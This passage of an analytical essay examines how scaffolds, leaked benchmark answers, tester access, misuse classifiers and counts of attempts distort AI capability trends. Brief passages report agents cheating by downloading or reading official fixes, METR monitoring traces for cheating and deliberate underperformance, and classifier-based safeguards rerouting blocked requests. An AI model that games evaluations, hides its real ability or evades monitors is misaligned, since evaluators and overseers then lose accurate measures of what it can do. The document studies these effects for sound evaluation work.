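METR's gain was much smaller than the one on SWE-bench Lite, probably because its basic scaffold already let GPT-4 run commands and see the results, which a scaffold that only retrieves text does not allow. METR also tried two popular open-source agents with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold. As in the newer scaffold comparisons, the largest gains seem to come from replacing a poor setup.

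### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Large jumps still happen. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) tested a procedure in which three models each wrote, checked and corrected proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. With another test-time method for improving their answers, GPT-5 had earlier scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. With the new procedure, each model solved five of the six problems and scored about 86%.

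Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the competition, so they could not have learned the answers in training. But there were only six problems. Repeated checking also uses a lot of test-time compute, so the gain is not all due to better prompts.

The scaffold from *StarHarness* raised scores by 10.7 to 46.3 points in all ten reported combinations of model and benchmark. These scores cover each whole benchmark, so they may include tasks that guided the search. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gain on each of the two benchmarks where it was tested. Similarly, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that another automated search helped Claude Haiku 4.5 more than the stronger Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench.

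Searching for a better scaffold sometimes produces no gain. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 70.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the benchmark's reference scaffold. A search produced ten alternatives, the best of which also scored 70.8%, while the other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. The best of ten noisy scores is normally an overestimate, so a tie is fairly good evidence that these alternatives were no better. However, the search was small, and a longer one might have found a better scaffold.

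This null result appears in an appendix. The main experiments used other models because those had more room to improve. That is a reasonable way to compare search methods, but if other teams do the same, published gains will overstate what a new scaffold adds to a typical model.

### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what people in a story know, believe and want. Each strong model received 195 example questions with answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times before a final test on 3,900 questions. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's average score.

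| Who wrote the scaffold | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nobody (plain prompt) | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 |
| Human researchers | 93.9 |

The best single run used a scaffold written by GPT-5.5 and scored 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% with the plain prompt, so a scaffold could raise the score far more than a bigger model could.

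It is not obvious which model should get credit for a score. In one run, Opus 4.7 wrote a program that scored 87.9% by answering essentially every question with fixed rules. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to that result, and replacing it with any other model would have produced about the same score. In another run, a scaffold written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.0% but used rules for only 46% of the questions, so the weaker model answered many of them itself.

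One of the four benchmarks, BigToM, was especially easy to reduce to rules. Its questions have two options, and with the plain prompt both GPT-5.4-mini and the generally stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Gemini's score is odd because it scored 98% on another of the benchmarks with the same prompt. When Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini, BigToM accounted for 96% of the gain. Part of that gain may come from working out how BigToM's questions are meant to be read.

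Qian and colleagues think that scaffolds mostly recover ability that a model has but fails to use. They point out that the gains were larger where the model had more room to improve, with a correlation of 0.75. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both quantities are calculated from the same baseline score. A baseline that is low by chance makes both the gain and the room for improvement look larger.

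The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself are a better guide to what its own weights could achieve, since the only outside help was the 195 answered examples. They added 22 points in the coding tool Cursor, compared with 27 for scaffolds by other models, and 17 points in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 31. The self-written scaffolds therefore produced between half and four-fifths of the average gain, although each of their results comes from only three runs.

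If evaluators retest a 2023 model with a scaffold written by a 2026 model, the new score partly measures the 2026 model, and nobody could have obtained it in 2023. It makes sense to date the gain from the release of the model that wrote the scaffold. A risk assessor should still count the gain towards what the old model can be made to do, especially if the old model is open-weight and the 2026 model refuses harmful requests.

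Testers can check how much the weaker model contributes by replacing it with a much weaker one or with random answers. Any remaining score comes from the scaffold. Testers can also measure scaffold-writing as a separate ability. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) does this by giving every model the same resources to improve another agent's scaffold and keeping the final test hidden.

Capability and elicitation are even harder to separate when an agent rewrites its own scaffold during a task. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents had four hours to make programs run faster. With an unchanged scaffold, they achieved an average speed-up of 1.44 times. A scaffold tuned in advance on other tasks did worse, at 1.28 times, but agents that revised their own scaffold as they worked reached 1.70 times, at a lower cost. Because the model produces these revisions, the gain should count as model capability. A reference series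 that does not let agents change their scaffold would miss this kind of progress.

### The best model against the best agent

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) plots two lines for performance on SWE-bench. The reference series shows the strongest model at each date in a basic ReAct scaffold. The frontier curve shows the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside the institute by then.

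The gap peaked in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%, apparently in percentage points. Historically, even the newest model in the basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation, so a good scaffold was worth more than a generation of model progress. The lines have converged since then. The UK AI Security Institute offers three possible reasons and does not choose between them:

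- Scaffolds may matter less as models improve.
- The benchmark may be saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that there is little left to gain.
- People may need time to build good scaffolds for the newest models.

Saturation almost certainly explains part of the convergence. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran SWE-bench Verified with a light scaffold in 2026, and its top models solved at least 90% of the problems in every difficulty band. Two lines that both approach 100% have to converge, regardless of how much scaffolds help on harder tasks.

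METR's 2026 test gives the first explanation some support, because commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage on a different set of tasks. But the explanation does not hold in general, since GPT-5.5 gained 28 points on ITBench from a new scaffold. A retest would be the best check on the third explanation. If models from late 2025 do much better on an unsaturated benchmark with scaffolds written a year later, the convergence occurred partly because better scaffolds had not yet been written.

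The upper line takes the best of many outside systems, some of which probably used more compute per task than the basic scaffold did. The size of the gap therefore reflects wider search and more test-time compute as well as better scaffolding.

### A forecast with weak and strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used the same contrast to make two forecasts. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a 50-message limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

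The forecasts work in two steps. The first fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. The second step fits an S-shaped curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores:

rating = c · date + d

score = σ(e · rating + f)

Here c, d, e and f are constants estimated from the data, and σ is the logistic function used for time horizons. The low-elicitation forecast uses only results from the simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast adds results from public leaderboards.

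For January 2026, the forecasts were 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong. The forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with weak elicitation and March 2026 with strong, so at that level better elicitation was equivalent to nearly two years of model progress. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the January forecasts were only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far fewer people had tried to build good scaffolds for it. A small gap can therefore reflect how little effort has gone into improving elicitation.

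The high forecast was fairly accurate. OpenAI reports a best score of 80.9% in February 2026, six points below the forecast for January. That gap is within the method's typical error of about 10 points in tests on older data.

The low forecast, 54% by January 2026, was much too low. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported a score of 65% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of code. The two simple scaffolds are not identical, but an 11-point difference is too large to ignore. The best score at about that time was 74.9%, so the gap between simple and elaborate systems was roughly 10 points, in line with the institute's chart, instead of the forecast 33.

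One likely reason, which Pimpale and colleagues had warned about, is that they fitted their trends mostly to models from before the shift to reasoning models, which make better use of test-time compute. If training now provides much of what elaborate scaffolds used to add, a forecaster who treats the 2024 gap as a fixed bonus will count much of it twice.

### Leaked answers

In a reference series, every gain counts as an improvement in the model, including gains from having seen the answers in training. Newer models have more recent training data, which is more likely to include the benchmark and discussions of it. A retest avoids most of this problem because both runs use the same weights, which have memorized the same material.

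To check whether SWE-bench Verified had leaked into training data, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled the setting in its reasoning from the software's later release notes.

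The 2026 results from Vals AI support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5 solved about 484 of the 500 problems, but OpenAI's audit had found about 82 with faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve as written. Even if all of Opus 5's roughly 16 failures were among those 82, it still passed about 66 of them. Correctly guessing what the tests required could explain some of these passes, but memorization is a likely explanation for many.

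Nobody has worked out how many points of the trend come from leaks. Older models had some exposure too. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), half the problems date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from a single well-known project, Django. The underlying dataset dates from October 2023, so models trained before then could have seen the projects and their fixes but not the benchmark itself.

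Answers can also leak through the test environment. When the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran models on SWE-Bench Pro, it found that agents with a command line could read the official fix in the project's version history or download it. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to the code-hosting site GitHub, but it warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that more powerful models may find other ways to get the fix. A leak that only a skilled agent can find will inflate scores at the newer end of a trend.

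The best protection against models having seen the test tasks in training is to use private tasks, or tasks written after the newest model's training data ends. Testers then have to run the older models on the same tasks to measure a trend.

### Outdated scaffolds and retired models

No scaffold suits all models equally well, and the mismatch can change over time. An old scaffold may have tools that new models were not trained to use, or limits that stop them from working for long enough. The new models then look weaker than they are, so the series understates progress.

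A fixed scaffold can also overstate progress. CAIS ran every model in Terminus 2, the reference scaffold from Terminal-Bench, and compared some of the results with those from OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex, but GPT-5.4 scored only 4 points higher. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is therefore 21 points larger in Terminus 2 than in Codex. Either GPT-5.4 is better at working with a bare command line, which is real but narrow progress, or something incidental about Terminus 2 lowered GPT-5's score.

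Using one fixed scaffold also distorts comparisons between companies. In Terminus 2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3 points higher than Anthropic had reported, while GPT-5.4 scored 7 points lower than OpenAI had reported. Brand and Denain found a larger difference with DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with their tools and 57.6% in the scaffold DeepSeek used. They say that developers tune their models for some scaffolds more than others, and that some models often failed to call the tools correctly.

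The scaffold with the fewest special features is probably the safest reference. The SWE-bench team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent for this purpose. Even mini-SWE-agent favours models trained to use a command line, so it helps to run a second scaffold occasionally, such as each developer's own. If the gap between scores on the two scaffolds stays constant across models, the reference series is a good guide to the rate of progress. If the gap widens or narrows, testers should report both trends.

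Retired models are the hardest problem to fix, because once a company withdraws a model, outsiders cannot run it in a new scaffold or on new tasks. They can use saved transcripts to correct scoring errors, but not to find out what the model would have done with better tools. Most models that remain available for retests are open-weight, and these have usually trailed the best commercial models.

Substituting a later version of a model for the original also causes errors. The UK AI Security Institute used later versions of some models released before 2025 but plotted them at the original release dates. If the later versions were better, the early points are too high and the trend is too flat, so the institute warns that it may be underestimating the pace of improvement.

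Benchmarks now stop being useful so quickly that testers regularly have to link results from one to the next. After SWE-bench Verified became unreliable, many developers moved to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the company's recommendation of that benchmark too. To link two benchmarks, testers need several models with scores on both. They should run the new tasks on older commercial models while those are still available, and keep a few open-weight models as permanent reference points.

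## Allowing for what evaluators could access

Evaluators cannot rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn, and they often cannot use the strongest version of a current model or see everything its developer sees. Most limits on access lower the measured score, but a few can raise it. If access changes over the years, the size of the error changes too, which distorts the measured trend.

### Which version the testers can run

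Readers who take a result from an old or cheap model to be about the best models will underestimate what AI can do. GPT-4 scores 12.63 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ECI. Gringras and Salahshoor counted 2,588 papers whose strongest model was GPT-3.5 Turbo even though GPT-4 was apparently already available. Some of these papers say only "ChatGPT", which they counted as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Safeguards against misuse have a similar effect. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners and gave Fable 5, the public version, classifiers that screen for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 when they do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills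 such as exploit development. A chart of public models could therefore show almost no progress in hacking between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, even though the underlying model had improved a lot.

The score also depends on how testers treat refusals. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that when a request to Fable 5 through the API triggers a classifier, testers can count the refusal as a failure or have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the classifiers block 30. Fable 5 solves 56 of the other 70, and Opus 4.8 would solve 12 of the blocked ones. The score is 56% if testers count refusals as failures, 68% if Opus 4.8 answers the blocked tasks, and 80% if testers leave those tasks out.

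A buyer can use the 68%, because that is what the product delivers, but a risk assessor needs a score for Mythos 5 itself, which most outside testers could not run. In Claude Code, the answers also did not mention the switch to Opus 4.8, so testers who did not search the logs for it could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

### What the testers can switch on

Turning reasoning off or setting it low usually lowers scores on hard tasks. For instance, a weaker model scored over 14 points higher with scaffolds that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at its highest reasoning effort than with scaffolds it wrote at low effort.

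Missing tools usually lower scores too. Not having the search tool lowers scores on SWE-bench Pro by about two points. But internet access can inflate scores if agents use it to download the answers.

Testers who cannot fine-tune a model may miss abilities that someone with access to the weights could bring out, so their results again tend to understate what the model can do. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect separately. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 combined limited fine-tuning with better prompts and tools, so it does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

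A small token budget lowers scores most on long tasks, which is why larger budgets lengthened time horizons so much in AISI's hacking tests.

The length of testing matters because evaluators need time to try different prompts, read transcripts and find faults in their own tasks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, staff reviewed many failed runs and found seven problematic tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the model's measured time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main estimate because reviewing only failed runs can only raise the result.

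### What the testers can see

Testers without access to a model's reasoning traces are more likely to miss deliberate underperformance, which makes the score too low, or cheating, which makes it too high. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's traces, though it called its evidence weak.

METR also used a monitor based on GPT-5 to look for cheating, and rescored clear cases as failures. Counting them as successes would have given a time horizon of 3 hours 50 minutes, about 40% longer. Access to the traces probably accounts for only part of that difference, since a record of the model's actions would reveal some of the cheating anyway.

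Only the company knows some relevant facts, such as whether its staff have a much better way of prompting the model. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. If a company keeps a better technique to itself, the measured score will be too low, and if it shares only its most impressive results, testers may overestimate the model.

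### What METR could conclude about Claude Mythos 5.2

METR's 2026 reports on Anthropic's models show how much an assessment can depend on the company's own information. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 through the API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not use the results to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. More days of access alone would not have fixed this, because METR needed more hard tasks.

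In September, METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It supplemented this with its own tests, run over ten business days with visible reasoning. METR also had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It noted that this work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

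METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2, published in November, again combined API access with a questionnaire and an interview. METR concluded that the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. It relied mainly on what Anthropic had told it and on a strong result on one task, a restricted version of the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

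Evidence of this kind can support a ranking of two models, but it is hard to turn into a point on a trend line. We can't infer much from one task about how large the improvement would be on other work. The conclusion also doesn't cover tasks where success is hard to check, which may include much of what researchers do.

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic also covered the same snapshot of the model and drew on much more internal information. METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9-fold, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR has therefore studied one model with two levels of access, but comparing the results does not show how access affects a score, because one result is about the model's abilities and the other is about the company's pace of research.

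### When access improves partway through a trend

Suppose a group tests one new model each year, and the models really improve by 5 points a year. After the third year, the group gets better access, which adds 6 points to any model's score. The table shows the scores the group could obtain.

| Model released in | Score with old access | Score with new access |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 34 | not tested |
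| Year 2 | 39 | not tested |
| Year 3 | 44 | 50 |
| Year 4 | 49 | 55 |
| Year 5 | not tested | 60 |

If the group plots only each model's first score, the scores are 34, 39, 44, 55 and 60. A straight line fitted to them rises 6.8 points a year instead of 5, and the 11-point jump in year 4 looks like a burst of progress. To make the scores comparable, the group tests the models from years 3 and 4 under both conditions. Each gains 6 points, so the group can add 6 to the scores from years 1 and 2 and recover the true slope.

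Testing new models under the old access conditions is usually easier than testing old models under the new ones. Testers can hide the reasoning traces from themselves, go back to the old token limit, or use the public version with its safeguards on. But getting traces for an old model requires the developer's help.

Internal information is harder to set aside, because evaluators cannot forget what they have read. They can write down their conclusions before seeing it, or ask a second team to work without it. METR came close to the first approach when it prepared its observations on Mythos 5.2 before finalising the high-access assessment, although the two pieces of work may have overlapped.

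Anthropic's newest models are well suited to measuring how safeguards affect test results. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A tester with access to both can run them on the same tasks and attribute any difference beyond chance to the safeguards.

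One bridging model is rarely enough. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points. Averaging the difference over four models halves that to 1.4. Using the same tasks in both conditions also reduces the error. METR notes that much of the uncertainty in its time horizons comes from the choice of tasks, which affects different measurements in similar ways.

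Using several bridging models also lets evaluators check whether better access helps them all equally. When METR left out the seven problematic tasks, the time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the comparison between them hardly changed. In AISI's hacking tests, however, larger token budgets made the whole trend steeper.

Applying the same correction to every old score doesn't work in a case like AISI's. If better access adds 2 points to the weakest old model and 10 to the strongest, adding the average of 6 to every old score makes the earliest scores too high and the trend too flat. It is better to publish a separate trend line for each access condition, using only models tested under that condition.

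The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its trends report that it "may generally underestimate the ceiling of capabilities". This distorts the estimated pace of progress only if the size of the shortfall changes over time. If the institute always measured half the true time horizon, its doubling time would still be right. It would overestimate the pace if its elicitation improved over time, and underestimate the pace if newer models increasingly needed more tokens than it allowed. The institute describes its doubling time of roughly eight months for hacking tasks as an upper bound, so it seems to expect that the true pace is at least that fast. Its later results with larger token budgets support this.

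### How far academic papers lag behind the best models

*Frontier Lag* measures how far tested models were behind the best available ones across a whole literature. For the September 2026 version, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to sort through 112,303 records and identify 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, education, coding, science and other applied areas. For each paper, they subtracted the ECI score of the strongest model tested from that of the best public model at the time of testing.

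The researchers could calculate this gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points, or roughly two doublings of the time horizon at the exchange rate that held when the index launched. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available. The gap grew by about 4 points per year of publication, while the best score rose by about 12.5 points a year. The tested models therefore improved only about two-thirds as fast as the frontier, so a trend drawn from academic papers would make progress look slower than it was.

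The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on assumed test dates. Most papers do not say when their tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Assuming an earlier date makes the gap smaller because the frontier was weaker then. The median gap was 14.84 points when they assumed no delay between testing and publication, and 3.83 points when they assumed a delay of 365 days.

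For the 746 papers that state their test date and could be scored, the median gap is 3.52 points. Perhaps the typical delay is closer to a year than to 180 days. But papers that state a test date may also differ from the rest. Among papers with readable full texts, 28% of those in medicine state one, compared with 5% in coding. Authors who are careful about dates may be more careful to test recent models.

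The researchers could help separate these explanations by applying the 180-day rule to the 746 papers, ignoring the dates they state. If the median gap rose to about 10 points, the rule would be inflating the main result. If it stayed near 3.5, these papers really would be closer to the frontier than most.

The evidence that the gap grew is stronger than the evidence for its size. The gap widened under every delay that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, though in one case by only 1.8 points a year.

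Vague model names cause a smaller error. The researchers counted 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5. Only 174 of those name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the others just say "ChatGPT". Guessing the version from the date, instead of assuming GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowers the overall median gap to 9.01 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not estimate how much of the gap comes from limited access and how much from cost or slow publication. A paper's findings can be correct despite a large gap, but about half the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and a reader may apply those conclusions to models the researchers never tested.

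### Why the multiplied losses are not an estimate

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several weaknesses in a test might combine. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and multiply it by nine factors for changes such as a lower-tier model, no reasoning, no tools and a worse scaffold. The product of the factors is 0.12, which leaves a score of 9.9%.

This calculation is meant as an illustration and should not be used to correct a real score. Multiplying the nine factors assumes that each loss is independent of the others, but the settings interact, and one can partly make up for another. Only three of the factors were measured directly on SWE-bench Verified. The other six are interpolated from the nearest published experiments.

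Four of the factors also include a change of model. The scaffold factor, 0.53, includes a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the tool factor, 0.69, includes a switch from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. The four factors multiply to 0.29, about 60% of the total decline on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent loss from poor elicitation may therefore be the difference between a 2026 model and a 2024 one.

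The result is also very sensitive to small errors in the factors. Nine factors of 0.95 would leave 63% of the original score, and nine of 0.90 would leave 39%.

### What the checklist asks for

The audit comes with a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, which has 13 items in four groups:

- The exact model version, the provider and method of access, and the dates of testing.
- The model's tier and the reason for choosing it, whether the paper's claims are about the frontier or only about models of that tier, and what the model is compared with.
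- Whether reasoning was on and at what effort, and which tools, scaffold and prompting strategy the researchers used.
- The sampling parameters, the number of runs, and whether the conclusions match the evidence.

Of 3,052 full-text papers, only 36 reported every setting that applied to the model they tested. Where a prompting strategy applied, about 72% of papers described it. Among papers testing models that can use tools, fewer than 6% said whether the model had access to any.

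Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact version, the scope of its claims or, where relevant, the reasoning setting. The checklist's separate specification instead requires the version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date is essential for trend data, since missing dates are why the audit's median could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 points.

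For trend data, testers should also record details missing from the 13 item titles: the token limit for each task, which safeguards were active, how they scored refusals, whether they could see reasoning traces, and how many days they had. Without that record, nobody can recreate the old conditions when access changes again.

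## Correcting for the number of attempts

Even if access, scaffolds and budgets stayed the same, the best score on a leaderboard would tend to rise as more teams entered. Similarly, a country that times 100,000 children over 100 metres will usually find a faster runner than a country that times 1,000, even if children in both countries are equally fast on average. The fastest child really is fast, but that child's time is poor evidence of how fast children are in general.

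AI results go through this kind of selection at several points. Developers choose among versions of a model before release, leaderboards put the best of many entries at the top, and companies announce the open problems their models solved, often without the number they tried. (Repeated attempts by one model, when the system picks its own answer, count as test-time compute.)

### The expected best of n entries

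Suppose the scores of n entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best score is

E[best] = μ + σ · m(n)

where m(n) is about 1.5 for 10 entries, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The table applies this to an invented benchmark on which the number of entries grows tenfold each year and σ is always 6 points. Each year's best score counts only that year's entries.

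| Year | Entries | Best score | Expected lead over the average | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 9.2 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 66 | 19.4 | 46.6 |

The record rose 16 points, but about 10 of those came from the extra entries, and the average system improved by about 6. The 6-point estimate is uncertain because the winner's luck varies from year to year, and its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 14 points.

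If every entry's score is public, plotting the median entry is better than applying the correction. The formula is useful when only the winning score and the number of entries are known, but then σ has to come from another source, such as a similar leaderboard.

How much to subtract also depends on why the scores differ. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on combining judgments, defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality and treats the rest as error. If reliability is 75%, about 11 points of the winner's 15-point lead in year 2 are real and about 4 are luck, so a fresh test would probably give the winner 56 instead of 60. A buyer should subtract only the 4 points, because the other 11 reflect the product's real quality, but someone asking how much the typical system improved should subtract all 15. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized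 experiments, similarly separates the overestimate of the winner's quality from the gap between the winner and the truly best option.

Careful testing can even be a disadvantage. If ten systems are equally good and one team measures its system without error, that team ranks first only when the other nine all score below their true level by chance, which happens about one time in 500.

### When the correction fails

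Entries are rarely independent. If 100 entries are ten systems, each in ten nearly identical versions, their best score will be close to the best of ten, and correcting for 100 attempts will subtract too much. Teams also copy the previous winner, so the average rises too. Under the formula, that rise counts as improvement in the systems, even though a wide search produced the copied method.

The effect of extra entries depends heavily on how scores are distributed. Going from 10 to 100 entries raises the expected best score by 0.97 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed, 0.28 if they are spread evenly between two limits, and 2.26 if they have a long upper tail (an exponential distribution). A benchmark where many systems score close to 100% may behave like the evenly spread case. A new and very hard benchmark, where most systems score near zero and a few do well, may be closer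 to the exponential case.

New entrants may also differ from the old ones. In the invented example, adding ninety weak student projects would hardly affect the record, but the formula would still subtract almost 6 points for them.

Errors in the number of entries matter less. If year 2 had 200 entries instead of 100, the correction would grow by only 1.4 points. A rough estimate of n is therefore usually good enough, as long as it includes unpublished entries.

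### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, is the best-documented case of unpublished entries. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 models using data on two million comparisons. They found that some developers tested many unreleased variants and published a score only for the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

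Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage for a family of variants with an average score of 1200. Their main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but their summary gives about 100 points from testing 10. Under the formula above, the first gain implies a standard deviation of 27 points and the second implies 65, so the two gains cannot come from the same simulation.

The site, now called Arena, objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose. It also objected that the simulation mixes chance in the votes with real differences between variants, and argued that helping developers find the better variant is part of a benchmark's job. In its public reply, Arena put the effect of chance alone at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the effect shrinks as new votes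 arrive. It promised that if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, it would label a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release.

Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained from the gap. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

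Small differences in score can greatly affect rank. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model on Arena beat the 20th only 58% of the time. On the usual rating scale, that win rate implies a gap of about 56 points, or an average of 3 points per place, so an 11-point advantage could be worth three or four places.

Hays and colleagues proved that entering copies of a model can help its developer even when voters behave exactly as the ranking formula assumes, because each copy gets its own random set of votes and so another chance at a high score. Their analysis covers copies that stay on the public leaderboard, so it does not measure the effect of private testing. To prevent this advantage, they propose that developers rank their own models. If the votes contradict a developer's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their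 scores, which removes nearly all the benefit of an extra copy.

For a trend in Arena scores, luck from private testing probably adds around ten points or less once models have several thousand votes. The gain from choosing a truly better variant does not shrink with more votes, and outsiders cannot estimate it without knowing how many variants each developer tested and how much the variants differed. Singh and colleagues also warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one customers can use.

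### Counting the failures in mathematics

Trying ten times as many problems can produce ten times as many discoveries, whereas a tenfold increase in entries raises a leaderboard record by a few points. A model that solves 9% of open problems will solve about 36 out of 400 and 360 out of 4,000. Dividing the number of discoveries by the number of problems tried corrects for this.

Companies often don't report the number of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave new results on ten open problems and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000 in tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who read this as a limit on the cost of each problem, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 100 problems at that price and solved ten, each solution would have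 cost $20,000.

OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried for its much larger release that October. The company reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that it had given the model about 4,000, a rate of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 234, or 5.9% of the problems tried. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), which hardly changes the rate.

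Almost all of the OpenAI math results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), so large teams of agents cannot explain most of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computation for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it reported a result.

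Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% rate with a 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A harder list of problems could explain the whole difference. Success rates can be compared over time only if the problems stay the same or are known to be equally difficult.

### Success rates on the Erdős problems

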